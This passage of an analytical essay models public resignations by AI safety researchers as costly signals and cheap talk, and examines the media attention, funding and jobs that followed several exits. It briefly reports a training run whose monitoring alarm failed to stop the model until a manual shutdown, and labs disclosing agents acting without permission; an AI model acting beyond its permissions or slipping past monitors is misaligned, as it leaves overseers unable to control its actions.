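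Refusing the reward may not restore the leaver's reputation. In one version of Bénabou and Tirole's model, people never turn down a payment, even in public, because observers would suspect them of doing it to look good. Publicity raises the same suspicion. In another case they work out, eight times as much publicity eventually only doubles the extra good deeds it encourages, because observers attribute more and more of them to image-seeking.

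Their theory is about the character of the person who acts. Nobody in the blood-donor experiment doubted that hospitals need blood. But the audience for a public exit wants to know about the lab, so damage to the researcher's reputation matters only to the extent that the accusation depends on the researcher's word.

### What the leaver chooses to say

A researcher who has decided to resign publicly forfeits the same shares whether her letter complains of careless testing or predicts the end of the world, so she gives up almost nothing more by using stronger language. The resignation may be a costly signal, but much of the letter is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make and that listeners cannot check.

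Cheap talk can still be informative if speaker and listener want similar things. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an expert who knows something a decision-maker does not, and who wants a somewhat different decision from the one the facts support. The paper proves that the expert can credibly report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Under some further assumptions, the decision-maker does better as the two sides' preferences grow closer.

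Suppose the danger at a lab is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. A researcher who leaves knows the figure and wants the public to believe it is 10 points higher. If the public took her figure literally, she would add 10. The public would learn to subtract 10, so she would add 20, and the public would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

She can still say "low" for anything below 30 and "high" for anything above it. The public then takes "low" to mean about 15 and "high" to mean about 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If the truth is exactly 30, she wants the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from either midpoint, so she has no reason to prefer one word. She does better with "low" below 30 and "high" above it, so the public can trust both words. With a bias of 10 points, she cannot credibly use more than two words. With a bias of 5 points she could use three, and with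 25 points or more nothing she said would be informative.

An audience that rewards only one message biases what the public hears from departing researchers. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $3 million by leaving, and the audience offers $3 million for a warning about extinction but nothing for a complaint about careless testing. If she is moderately worried about the testing, she will not give up $3 million to say so. She would lose nothing by leaving with a warning about extinction, and she might sincerely persuade herself that careless testing leads to extinction. The public then hears too much about extinction and too little about testing.

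Statements that earn no reward become more credible by comparison. If a leaver makes the narrow complaint when the dramatic one would have paid, she gives up $3 million. Remarks that weaken her own story also become more credible. David Robinson, for example, probably gained nothing with OpenAI's opponents by calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working.

A leaver who makes a false statement can be sued or ruin their reputation. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, models an expert who communicates through two channels, only one of which penalizes misreporting. As that penalty shrinks, the results approach those of pure cheap talk, where misreporting carries no direct penalty. A small risk of embarrassment therefore does little to deter a leaver who stands to gain a lot by exaggerating.

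People may be more honest than these theories assume. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* found that in laboratory versions of the game, senders' messages were more informative, and receivers relied on them more, than the theory predicts. The theory also assumes that listeners know exactly how biased the speaker is. In practice, the public has to guess what a departing researcher wants, and different people guess differently.

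### Rewards for being right

Some rewards, such as a reputation for foresight, depend on whether the leaver's warning later comes true. Suppose a fund promises $2 million to any leaver who turns out to be right, and everyone expects the truth to come out.

If researchers know for certain whether their lab has a serious problem, the promise makes exits more informative than they would be without a reward. A researcher at a lab with a problem expects the reward, so her net cost is $1 million and she leaves with a probability of 84.1 percent. At a sound lab she expects no reward, so her net cost stays at $3 million and she leaves with a probability of 0.135 percent. These probabilities give a likelihood ratio of about 620.

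Researchers are rarely so certain. Suppose instead that she can judge the lab only by her own level of concern, and that she starts from the same 20 percent chance of a problem as the observer. At a concern of 1.85, she would put the chance at about 58 percent. The promise is then worth about $1.15 million to her and lowers her net cost to $1.85 million, the point at which she is ready to leave. The ratio is about 17, and her exit raises the observer's estimate of the chance of a problem to 81 percent. Her exit is weaker evidence than one without any reward, but considerably stronger than one that earns $2 million regardless of the facts.

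Such a promise deters people who know their accusation is false, but not people who are sincere and wrong, because they expect to collect. It also works only if the claim can be settled while the reward is still worth having. An investigator can establish within months whether a lab falsified a test, but a prediction of human extinction can't be confirmed while anyone is alive to be paid.

### Concern that predates the job

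Ben Goertzel objected that Jacob Coxon was already convinced of the danger before he worked at a frontier lab. To add this to the model, suppose that a researcher's earlier beliefs add 2 to her concern wherever she works. Her average concern is now 4 at a lab with a serious problem and 2 at a sound one. With no reward and a net cost of $3 million, the probability that she leaves publicly is 84.1 percent at the first lab and 15.9 percent at the second, a likelihood ratio of 5.3.

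A $2 million reward would have had the same effect, so long-held convictions can weaken the evidence about the lab as much as money does.

The net cost of leaving publicly may also have fallen while the researcher worked at the lab, because most of her shares had vested or because earlier leavers had found good jobs. She might then leave publicly without having seen anything new.

People who speak from conviction alone can also affect the way informed people communicate. *Bayesian Bullshit* (2024) extends the cheap-talk model to speakers who may know nothing about the facts. If the uninformed speakers always want a stronger reaction, both listeners and informed speakers end up worse off, because the informed speakers change what they say. By analogy, a researcher who has seen a specific failure may find it harder to convey how serious it is when others warn of danger regardless of what they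 have seen.

### Claims that others can check

These calculations all assume that the observer's only evidence is the researcher's decision to leave. Suppose she also publishes an internal test report, outsiders confirm it is genuine, and such a report is 50 times more likely to exist at a lab with a serious problem than at a sound one. The report alone raises the chance of a serious problem from 20 to 93 percent, regardless of what she gave up by leaving.

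Economists distinguish such evidence from cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a line of research, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Their bias then shows in what they leave out. A departing researcher who hopes the lab's opponents will welcome her may publish the one alarming test report and withhold nine reassuring ones, so an observer should ask what else she had access to.

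A reward for speaking out may do more good than harm when outsiders can check the claims. In the model, only 15.9 percent of researchers at a lab with a serious problem speak out if it costs them $3 million, but 97.7 percent do if a reward covers the loss. With the same reward, half the researchers at sound labs also issue warnings. If a competent investigator can dismiss those quickly, the public gains many true warnings and only some work is wasted. If nobody can check the claims, the public has little means of telling which of the many departing researchers to believe.

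## Media attention: how much leavers get and what it is worth

Attention is the first reward a leaver gets and the easiest for outsiders to see, but its value is hard to estimate. A researcher who resigns to warn people needs an audience whether or not she enjoys having one, so observers can infer little from a large audience about why she left.

### How a resignation becomes news

Media attention usually starts with something the leaver writes. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a farewell message on the company's internal Slack and put it on her personal Substack a few days later, according to Futurism. Steven Adler waited until January 2025 to announce that he had left the year before. Mrinank Sharma posted a letter on X that had four footnotes and ended with a poem. At this stage leavers control the wording, the date, the length and how much they say about the employer,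 but not whether anyone outside their field reads it.

Some leavers give one newspaper the story first, as Jacob Coxon did with the *Wall Street Journal*. Others give an exclusive months after leaving, as Daniel Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI in April 2024 and spoke to Fortune (2024) in August. The leaver chooses the reporter, can often agree a date, and decides what to hand over. The reporter then controls the story, and a competent one will ask the lab for its side. When CNN covered Sharma's letter, for example, Anthropic thanked him for his work but pointed out that he had been neither its head of safety nor in charge of its broader safeguards.

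An opinion essay gives the leaver more room. Zoë Hitzig announced her resignation in the *New York Times* and David Robinson explained his in *The Atlantic*. Editors decide whether to run the essay and usually write the headline, but the leaver makes the argument in their own words and reaches readers who would scroll past a stranger's thread. Another outlet may still break the news first. Business Insider first reported that Robinson had left, according to a TechCrunch story summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

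Other people then spread the story. A leaver can ask friends and advocacy groups to help, as Lambert suspects Coxon did, but many people share a resignation without being asked. The Cornell researcher J. Nathan Matias linked to Robinson's essay on Mastodon the day it came out and called Robinson one of the wisest and most principled people he knew (Matias, 2026).

News agencies, radio and television are the last to cover a resignation. The Deccan Chronicle, an Indian newspaper, had carried Bloomberg's report on Robinson by 4 October. Talk 1200, a conservative talk station in Boston, carried the story a day later (*OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken*, 2026). On 10 October Robinson spoke to NPR, the American public radio network (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). By this point a leaver can do little to influence the coverage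 except accept or refuse interviews. Some headlines about Robinson mentioned nuclear safeguards and others a broken culture, but none of these mentioned his praise of his colleagues. The American Bazaar gave Sharma's name correctly at first and then called him "Shah".

### Five exits compared

View counts are available for two of the five. Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's resignation post, and roughly 1 million views and 5,000 reposts for Sharma's letter in its first 48 hours. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* gives more than 7 million views for Sharma's letter. The two view counts for the letter probably come from different days.

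If the higher count is right, Sharma's letter got more views than Leike's post, even though Leike directly accused OpenAI and Sharma referred to Anthropic only vaguely. Evidently, a serious charge is not what makes a resignation spread. View counts also overstate readership, because X can count the same person more than once and counts someone who glances at the first line the same as someone who reads to the end.

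| Leaver | Where the exit appeared | Reported views | Later coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, May 2024 | X | 6.1 million (Lichtenberg) | Journalists still quoted him in September 2026 |
| Steven Adler, January 2025 | X | No figure | *Fortune* article on 28 January |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Letter on X | 1 million in 48 hours (Lichtenberg); over 7 million (The Deep Dive) | Television news a week later |
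| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | *New York Times* essay | No figure | CNN's business newsletter within days |
| David Robinson, October 2026 | *Atlantic* essay | No figure | NPR interview a week later |

Initial coverage seems to last about a week. Sharma posted his letter on Monday 9 February, and Scripps News, an American television network, reported on that week's departures the following Monday (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). Robinson's NPR interview came seven days after his essay.

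After that, journalists mostly mention a leaver again when somebody else resigns. Nolan (2025) quoted Leike in an article about Adler, and The Deep Dive quoted him in its piece on Sharma. On 19 September 2026, soon after Coxon's thread, HuffPost's Greek edition retold the stories of nine earlier leavers alongside his (Nikitas, 2026, *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*). A good phrase helps, as with Leike's "shiny products", which journalists have been repeating for more than two years. But leavers don't choose when this later coverage appears, and it is usually a sentence or two in an article about someone else.

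Some of the attention would have come anyway, because some leavers were already prominent. Leike had jointly led one of OpenAI's best-known teams. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, was famous long before he left Google in May 2023 and told the *New York Times* about his fears. A junior researcher who resigned the same way could not expect as much attention.

### Exits that few people noticed

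Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described a slow, steady and uncoordinated exodus. The two departures that made headlines were Leike's and Ilya Sutskever's, which Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, called the highest-profile ones. Lawfare also named two others who had left, Cullen O'Keefe and Kokotajlo himself, both from OpenAI's governance team.

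Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for AGI, left later in 2024. *End of an Era*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, reports that he complained about corner-cutting on safety but took care not to single out OpenAI. His departure helped prompt Campbell's. She wrote that some of the past year's changes had unsettled her. Futurism began its story about her departure with "Yet another OpenAI researcher".

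Two other researchers, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, left Anthropic the week before Sharma did and got one sentence near the end of The Deep Dive's article about him. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics and reportedly its only dedicated ethicist, left in the summer of 2026, less than a year after she joined. The *Financial Times* and the consumer technology site Tom's Guide (*OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*) covered her departure, but it never became a national debate.

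Anyone who estimates a leaver's likely audience from the famous cases will guess far too high. In an invented example, one leaver in fifteen reaches 6 million people and each of the others reaches 50,000. The average is about 450,000, nine times what fourteen of the fifteen reach. Real figures would need careful interpretation because many obscure leavers chose to be obscure, and the attention they got doesn't show how much a public warning would have brought them. Campbell and Brundage are better guides because both published their reasons. They reached a mostly specialist audience.

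### Influence for the cause and gain for the leaver

An audience can help both a leaver and the leaver's cause. Critics of public exits usually have the personal benefit in mind, but the benefit to the cause can affect the evidence too.

The hypothetical researcher loses $3 million by speaking out. If a large audience makes a warning worth 50 percent more to anyone who is concerned, she speaks out when her concern exceeds $2 million instead of $3 million. Half the researchers at a lab with a serious problem would do so, as would 2.3 percent of those at a sound lab. A public resignation would then imply an 85 percent chance that the lab has a serious problem, down from 97 percent. A $1 million payment would have the same effect.

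A large enough payment would tempt a researcher who has no concern to spread a warning, but she gains nothing from influence, however big the audience. The hope of influence can therefore lead more people who are sincere but wrong to speak out, though it gives nobody a reason to fake concern.

The evidence that exits have influenced anything is mixed. Leike's posts influenced debate by giving critics facts, which falls well short of changing policy. He wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" (computing power), and Lawfare used this to argue that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

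The political response to Coxon was much faster. Within about two days, according to Lichtenberg, a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce severe risks from AI, also saw a surge of public attention after the thread. But according to its newsletter, the labs' chief executives contributed to the surge by calling for a slowdown themselves (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*), so nobody can say how much of the response one resignation would have produced without those calls.

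Robinson said he wanted influence. He had concluded that the push for safety would have to come from outside the company, according to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article that discusses his essay at length. OpenAI shelved the launch of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in the same week. Constantin reports that the model had failed the company's own safety tests, so Robinson may not have influenced the decision.

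Private gain from media attention is harder to find. Press interviews are a kind of recognition, but news organisations rarely pay for them, and the fee for an essay is trivial compared with a frontier lab's salary. No book advance or speaking fee appears in the accounts of these five exits. This is only weak evidence that there were none, since people tend to sign such deals months later and don't always announce them.

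A leaver who posts on X can probably make money most easily from the followers the post brings. If one view in a thousand produces a follower, and 2 percent of followers pay $100 a year for a newsletter, seven million views (the higher figure for Sharma) would bring in $14,000 a year. The 100 million or more views of Coxon's thread would bring in at least $200,000 a year, a good income for a writer, though he would have to keep writing to earn it. At these made-up rates, an audience the size of Leike's or Sharma's would not justify giving up a lab's pay, but one the size of Coxon's would begin to matter, at least to someone with few shares to lose.

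Sharma announced plans that would make little use of such a following. He intended to return to Britain, study poetry, "become invisible", and take up facilitation, coaching and community work. A well-known name might bring a coach clients, but his wish to become invisible suggests he wasn't looking for them. Tech Brew doubted that anyone would slow the industry down by raising vague existential concerns on X and then disappearing. Of the five, he is the clearest case of someone who reached a wide audience without helping his cause or, as far as anyone can tell, himself.

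Hitzig's essay had a narrower target, ChatGPT's new advertisements, and compared OpenAI's path to Facebook's. Unlike Sharma's letter, it had a practical use, because readers could check whether OpenAI kept its promises.

### Hostile attention

A view count includes both people who admire the leaver and people who are laughing at him. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* called Sharma's letter one of the "wackiest" its readers would ever see and made fun of his citation of a book on "CosmoErotic Humanism". The article added to his fame, but it is hard to see how it rewarded him.

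Critics attacked Robinson over his money. ifanr's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信* (2026), a Chinese report, describes a proposal on X that everyone who announces they are leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience should disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. The joke was that people find their moral compass once their grandchildren no longer need to work. A commenter on the forum Hacker News mockingly paraphrased Robinson as saying that he had made enough money in AI and could now speak freely about it.

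The proposal is sensible, even if the people who made it were sneering. An observer who knew what a leaver had sold, kept and forfeited could estimate the cost of the exit instead of guessing, and the results might embarrass some leavers and vindicate others.

People praised Robinson for different reasons. Matias, who knows him personally, vouched for his character and wrote that people should take notice when such a man decides he cannot fix a problem from inside. Another reader, also quoted by ifanr, thought the essay was the best of its kind so far because it treated safety as a practical subject with an existing literature. Such praise helps a leaver's career more than brief attention from a million strangers, and it probably depends more on how good the argument is than on how alarming it is.

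Hostile coverage hurts the leaver more than the cause. A mocking article still spreads the warning, though its readers may be less inclined to believe it, while the leaver has to endure the hostility, which at its worst becomes harassment. A bigger audience brings more hostile attention as well as more friendly attention, so the leaver's personal benefit may not grow in proportion to the audience.

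### What leavers could expect after September 2026

Before September 2026, the precedents for a researcher considering a public exit were a few posts with several million views, some thoughtful essays, and many farewells that hardly anyone outside the field had read. Lambert compares those earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. Coxon's thread then reached an audience more than ten times the size of Leike's or Sharma's, and people at the labs saw how much attention it got.

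The new interest brought unexpected attention to people who had already left. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) reports that on 5 October *New York Magazine* published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind who had left in different years. Those who resigned in 2024 or 2025 can't have done so in the hope of such an interview. One person Huxiu quotes planned to stop taking part, resign and probably tell everyone, but had no idea what to do after that.

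People who leave later are in a different position, but how different depends on how likely they think they are to reach a vast audience. If that audience is worth $2 million to a researcher and she thinks she has a one in ten chance of reaching it, her expected gain is $200,000. In the model, this lowers the chance of a problem, given her exit, only from 97 to about 95 percent. If she is sure of reaching the audience, the chance falls to 57 percent, but it would be unreasonable to be sure after one such success. Lichtenberg mentions research on information cascades, in which people copy one another instead of judging for themselves. These often start from something as arbitrary as the time of a post, which a leaver can't plan for, and the next warning will also be less novel.

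If the prospect of fame is prompting people to leave, exits after September should be more frequent or more theatrical, or should come from people with less to report. Robinson's exit is the obvious one to check, and its timing fits. On 10 September, just after Coxon's thread appeared, he was still advertising on X for an editor to join his team, according to 新智元. He left within a month, having seen how much attention a public exit could attract.

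The content fits a bid for attention much less well, because someone seeking the largest possible audience would probably have written more about extinction and less about safety engineering. Robinson had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework (its rules for handling dangerous capabilities) and overseen the safety reports for twelve frontier releases. He described a training run in which the monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop the model, which continued until somebody shut it down by hand two and a half hours later. Investigators could check this account. He also wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe.

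The format was not new either, since Hitzig had announced her exit in a national publication eight months earlier. But journalists now presented the story as part of a wider pattern. TechCrunch's article, which InternetUA (2026) ran in Ukrainian, set Robinson's comments beside Coxon's, and Bloomberg wrote of a "growing chorus" of worried employees. Robinson also had reasons to leave in those weeks that were unrelated to publicity, as OpenAI kept disclosing new cases of agents acting without permission. We can't tell from one exit which of these explanations is right.

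Data on more exits would help show how much attention resigning brings, and so would a comparison with people who stayed. Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of the risk of extinction in September, and news outlets around the world reported it while he kept his job at Anthropic. Constantin reports that staff at several leading labs issued warnings in the same weeks. Employees who mainly wanted to be heard had just seen that they could do so without resigning, so the attention they would gain by leaving is only what a resignation adds to the attention they could get while staying.

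## Welcome, funding and jobs after leaving

Media attention fades within weeks, but a job or a grant can replace part of a lab salary for years, so employment is a more plausible way to offset the losses from a public exit. But experience at a frontier lab is also valuable to researchers who leave quietly. A good job after a public exit is therefore a reward for the criticism only if it is better than the job the same person would have found by leaving quietly.

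### What the best-known critics did next

Daniel Kokotajlo's career after OpenAI is the strongest example supporting the view that public resignations are rewarded. According to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he announced his resignation on the forum LessWrong in April 2024 after two years at the company. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of how AI will develop and runs exercises in which players act out a crisis as the US president, China or the head of a leading lab.

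The project attracted money quickly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $505,000 for it in the year he resigned. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $2,035,000 for the following year, the largest amount on that list. This includes $95,000 that the project had already received and a promise to match up to $500,000 of other people's donations. The project announced the remaining $1.44 million grant in September 2025 on its fundraising page, Manifund's *AI Futures Project*, along with $3.05 million from private donors.

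That makes about $5 million without the matching money, but it went to the organisation, not to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project now lists seven staff, including him, and the money has to cover everyone's pay. His net cost depends on his own salary. American charities must report their leaders' pay in public tax returns, so a critic who thinks he gained financially by leaving could check.

It is also hard to tell how much of the money was due to the resignation. Kokotajlo had become known as a forecaster in 2021, before he joined OpenAI, for a scenario of the years to 2026 that many readers later thought had held up well. The fund quadrupled its recommendation only after April 2025, when the project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might overtake people, which drew about a million visitors. He had resigned a year earlier, but the resignation may still have helped *AI 2027*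 find readers, since journalists and policymakers had already heard of Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI.

Two donors explained their reasons on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects. Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, wrote mostly about the quality of *AI 2027*, but also thought Kokotajlo's "positive reputation as a whistleblower" would help the team win public and political attention. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, cited the team's accomplishments and did not mention the resignation. Both gave small sums, so their comments are only weak evidence of why the larger donors gave.

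Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 and launched his nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), fifteen months later, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI works on standards for outside auditors and argues that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", in the words of Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, some of it from employees of AI companies, who "know where the bodies are buried", as Brundage put it in a remark quoted by The Decoder.

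In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists the other funders, including Coefficient Giving, the investor Geoff Ralston and a company that insures AI systems. No donor provides more than half the money. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have also offered free use of their models, so OpenAI is willing to help an institute run by one of its milder critics.

Brundage is also a senior fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and advises Epoch AI and the RAND Corporation, according to IFP's *Miles Brundage*. He mentors newcomers to the field as well, according to MATS's *Miles Brundage*. But he had worked on AI policy for more than a decade, at Oxford and then for seven years at OpenAI, and a former head of policy research would normally receive such invitations whether or not he had criticised anyone.

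Steven Adler and Page Hedley lead Guidelight AI Standards, one of the two nonprofits that supported the July 2026 letter from lab employees. Before founding Guidelight, Adler worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, according to Wang. The institute promotes technological progress and is not really part of the critic network. Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, from 2024 to 2025. He had been a policy adviser at OpenAI years earlier, but became a prominent critic only in 2025, when he helped lead a campaign against the company's plans to change its nonprofit structure. Any benefit he has gained from criticising OpenAI did not come from resigning in protest.

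Jan Leike had the easiest transition. Within two weeks of his posts about OpenAI's "shiny products", he announced that he was joining Anthropic, another frontier lab, to continue the same research. He received a new grant of shares in Anthropic, which investors then valued at less than $20 billion and which has since prepared to list at up to a hundred times as much. He couldn't have known that it would grow so fast. He also didn't need a public quarrel with OpenAI to get the job, since he was one of the best-known researchers in his field and had written an influential 2017 paper with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive.

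Less famous critics have found work too. Rosie Campbell, whose farewell message reached few people outside the field, became managing director of Eleos AI, a small nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration.

### How money reaches people who leave

A leaver who wants to start a nonprofit has only a few large funders to approach. One of them, Coefficient Giving, works like a conventional foundation, with staff who study a field and choose grantees. It supports AVERI but gives much more to some organisations unconnected to any resignation. In October 2026 it gave the research group Epoch AI $22.7 million, three times what AVERI had raised by its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Our funding*. Another research nonprofit, FAR.AI, announced a larger total from several funders in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Both groups are older than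 AVERI and employ more people, so the sums aren't directly comparable, but founders can evidently raise large sums without denouncing a lab.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its grants by asking outside evaluators how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant, given how much the applicant has already received. Suppose an evaluator directing $200,000 rates each of the first 100,000 dollars for one group at 10 points, each of the next 100,000 at 4, and every dollar for another group at 6. Each group would get $100,000. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money in 2025, used a similar method to specify how much he wanted to defer to each of the twelve evaluators, and he could adjust the final amounts.

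One or two enthusiastic evaluators can therefore get a group funded when the others are indifferent, so a leaver who applies needs to persuade only a few of the people Tallinn trusts. In 2025 one panel recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, and another recommended $46,000. In 2024 most of the grant recommended for Kokotajlo's project came from a panel of specialists in freedom, and a year later three-quarters came from the main panel.

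Some of those people are in the critic network. The main panel of six in 2025 included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project used to do research there. Someone could fairly cite these ties as evidence that the labs' opponents favour their allies. But the same round recommended $1,022,000 for a RAND centre and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 organisations in the round and reports that 86 percent of the money went to AI. The average was about $390,000 per organisation, so Kokotajlo's project did unusually well, but most of the groups did not owe their funding to a former lab employee.

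Smaller sums used to come from EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund, which made many grants to individuals. EA Funds reports that the fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or about $43,000 each. The fund closed in 2026. A new Transformative AI Fund has taken over much of its work and will typically make grants below $150,000. That could support a researcher for a year, but it would replace little of the value of the shares that a lab employee forfeits.

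The managers of the old fund are distributing most of its remaining money through Lightcone Commons, a platform that uses the same method as Tallinn's fund. Its first round should pay out between $15 million and $25 million, some of it from Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. A reader replied that in such a small field many grants would go to friends and former colleagues of the grantmakers. They thought this was inevitable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it.

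Neither the announcement of Tallinn's 2025 round nor the rules of the Transformative AI Fund mention leaving or criticising a lab. The new fund accepts applications from anyone with an early-stage project. Its managers want to make it less frightening to give up "a safe job" for months of uncertain fundraising. That would help a researcher who resigns publicly from a lab, but no more than one who leaves quietly or a lecturer who leaves a university.

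The AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund is the closest thing to a fund for people who speak out. AIWI says that current and former employees of AI companies can apply without proving financial need. The fund covers legal expenses, so a $50,000 grant would offset a leaver's legal costs but not leave them better off than if they had never needed a lawyer. The fund may not be available, because Civic Tech Field Guide listed it as inactive in April 2026.

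Funders' published rules don't fully explain why people get money. An evaluator may privately credit an applicant for a brave resignation, and the individuals who gave Kokotajlo's project $3.05 million did not have to explain why. Controversy can also put donors off. Caleb Parikh, who led the Long-Term Future Fund, wrote that some of the grants he most wanted to make had created legal or reputational risks for the charity that housed the fund. His examples of difficult cases included work close to policy and advocacy. A former lab researcher who is outspoken and wants to campaign may therefore be harder to fund than a quiet one who wants to do research.

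### People who left without criticising

People who left OpenAI quietly have raised billions of dollars, which shows that lab experience can attract funding without any public criticism. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence a month after he left in May 2024, and it had raised about $3 billion by the following spring. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left that September, saying she wanted time for her own exploration. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, raised about $2 billion in 2025, before it had released a product. One of its co-founders, Lilian Weng, had been a vice president in charge of safety research at OpenAI.

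| Leaver | Departure from OpenAI | What followed | Money raised by the new organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Public exit, April 2024 | AI Futures Project | About $5 million by September 2025 |
| Jan Leike | Public exit, May 2024 | Research at Anthropic | None needed |
| Miles Brundage | Mild criticism, October 2024 | AVERI | $7.5 million by January 2026 |
| Steven Adler | Public exit, late 2024 | Guidelight AI Standards | No figure |
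| Ilya Sutskever | Quiet exit, May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | About $3 billion by spring 2025 |
| John Schulman | Quiet exit, August 2024 | Research at Anthropic | None needed |
| Mira Murati | Quiet exit, September 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab | About $2 billion in 2025 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissal, April 2024 | Investment fund | More than $1.5 billion under management in 2025 |

The two groups' totals differ by a factor of several hundred, but that ratio doesn't measure the financial effect of staying silent. Investors buy a share of a company's future profits, while donors get no financial return. Sutskever and Murati had also held much more senior jobs than Kokotajlo or Adler, and no investor would have given a governance researcher a billion dollars to train models, regardless of how he resigned.

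A fairer comparison is between people who had similar jobs. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left three months after Leike and also went to Anthropic to work on alignment. He said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. The two men were about equally eminent and got much the same job, so Leike's criticism seems to have neither helped nor hurt him with his next employer. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which may be relevant.

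Cullen O'Keefe left OpenAI's governance team in the same year as Kokotajlo, but without a public complaint, and became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a nonprofit. Both men ended up in senior positions at small organisations that suited their skills, though Kokotajlo became far better known and now runs his own group. Any advantage he gained from leaving publicly was probably the larger audience and the freedom to choose his own agenda. Someone who cares about AI risk would value both highly, but an opportunist would find it harder to profit from them.

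OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information, so his case differs from those of researchers who resigned. He said that he had only shared a harmless document with outside researchers, and that his memo to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he predicted that AI would match human researchers within a few years and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. He then started an investment fund based on that forecast.

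His dismissal gave him a story to tell and the essay made him famous, but investors gave him money because they thought he could predict which companies would benefit from AI. He has probably earned more than any of the public critics. A warning that everybody should stop building the technology is much harder to turn into a business than a forecast investors can profit from.

These cases suggest that people do well after leaving a frontier lab mainly because they worked there. Suppose a research job at a nonprofit is worth $1 million to a leaver over a few years, and criticizing the lab publicly raises her chance of getting it from 60 to 80 percent. The job's expected value to her rises from $600,000 to $800,000, so the criticism is worth $200,000. If she got the job, an outsider who counted all of it as a reward for the criticism would overestimate that reward fivefold.

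### Standing in the safety community

The welcome includes admiration as well as money. Many people in the safety community admire Kokotajlo, and some organisations use his name. Forethought, a research nonprofit, includes his praise in the testimonials on its website. *Time* put him on its 2024 list of the hundred most influential people in AI. His project also reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, received *AI 2027* positively, so Kokotajlo's standing extends to people who run the labs.

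Nanda's comment on Manifund suggests that people admire the sacrifice itself. He described Kokotajlo as someone who had "tried to walk away from large amounts of money", writing "tried" because OpenAI later let Kokotajlo keep his shares. This admiration affects an observer's reasoning differently from a fixed payment, because researchers who give up little by leaving receive little of it.

Suppose the community's goodwill is worth 50 cents for every dollar a leaver visibly gives up. A researcher who forfeits $3 million would then lose $1.5 million on balance. In the model used earlier, her public exit would still raise the estimated chance of a serious problem at the lab from 20 to 72 percent. With a fixed reward of $3 million, it would rise only to 33 percent. The argument's weakness is that admirers rarely know what a leaver gave up, so someone who had already sold most of his shares might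 enjoy the same reputation as someone who lost everything.

Working at a lab also brings prestige, often more than leaving one. 80,000 Hours has long steered talented people towards jobs at the leading labs. In July 2024 Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, argued in a forum post that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at OpenAI, partly because of how the company had treated departing staff. 80,000 Hours answered that it would keep listing the roles it thought useful for safety or security. Respected people in the same community therefore disagreed in 2024 about whether joining OpenAI was a service to humanity or a mistake.

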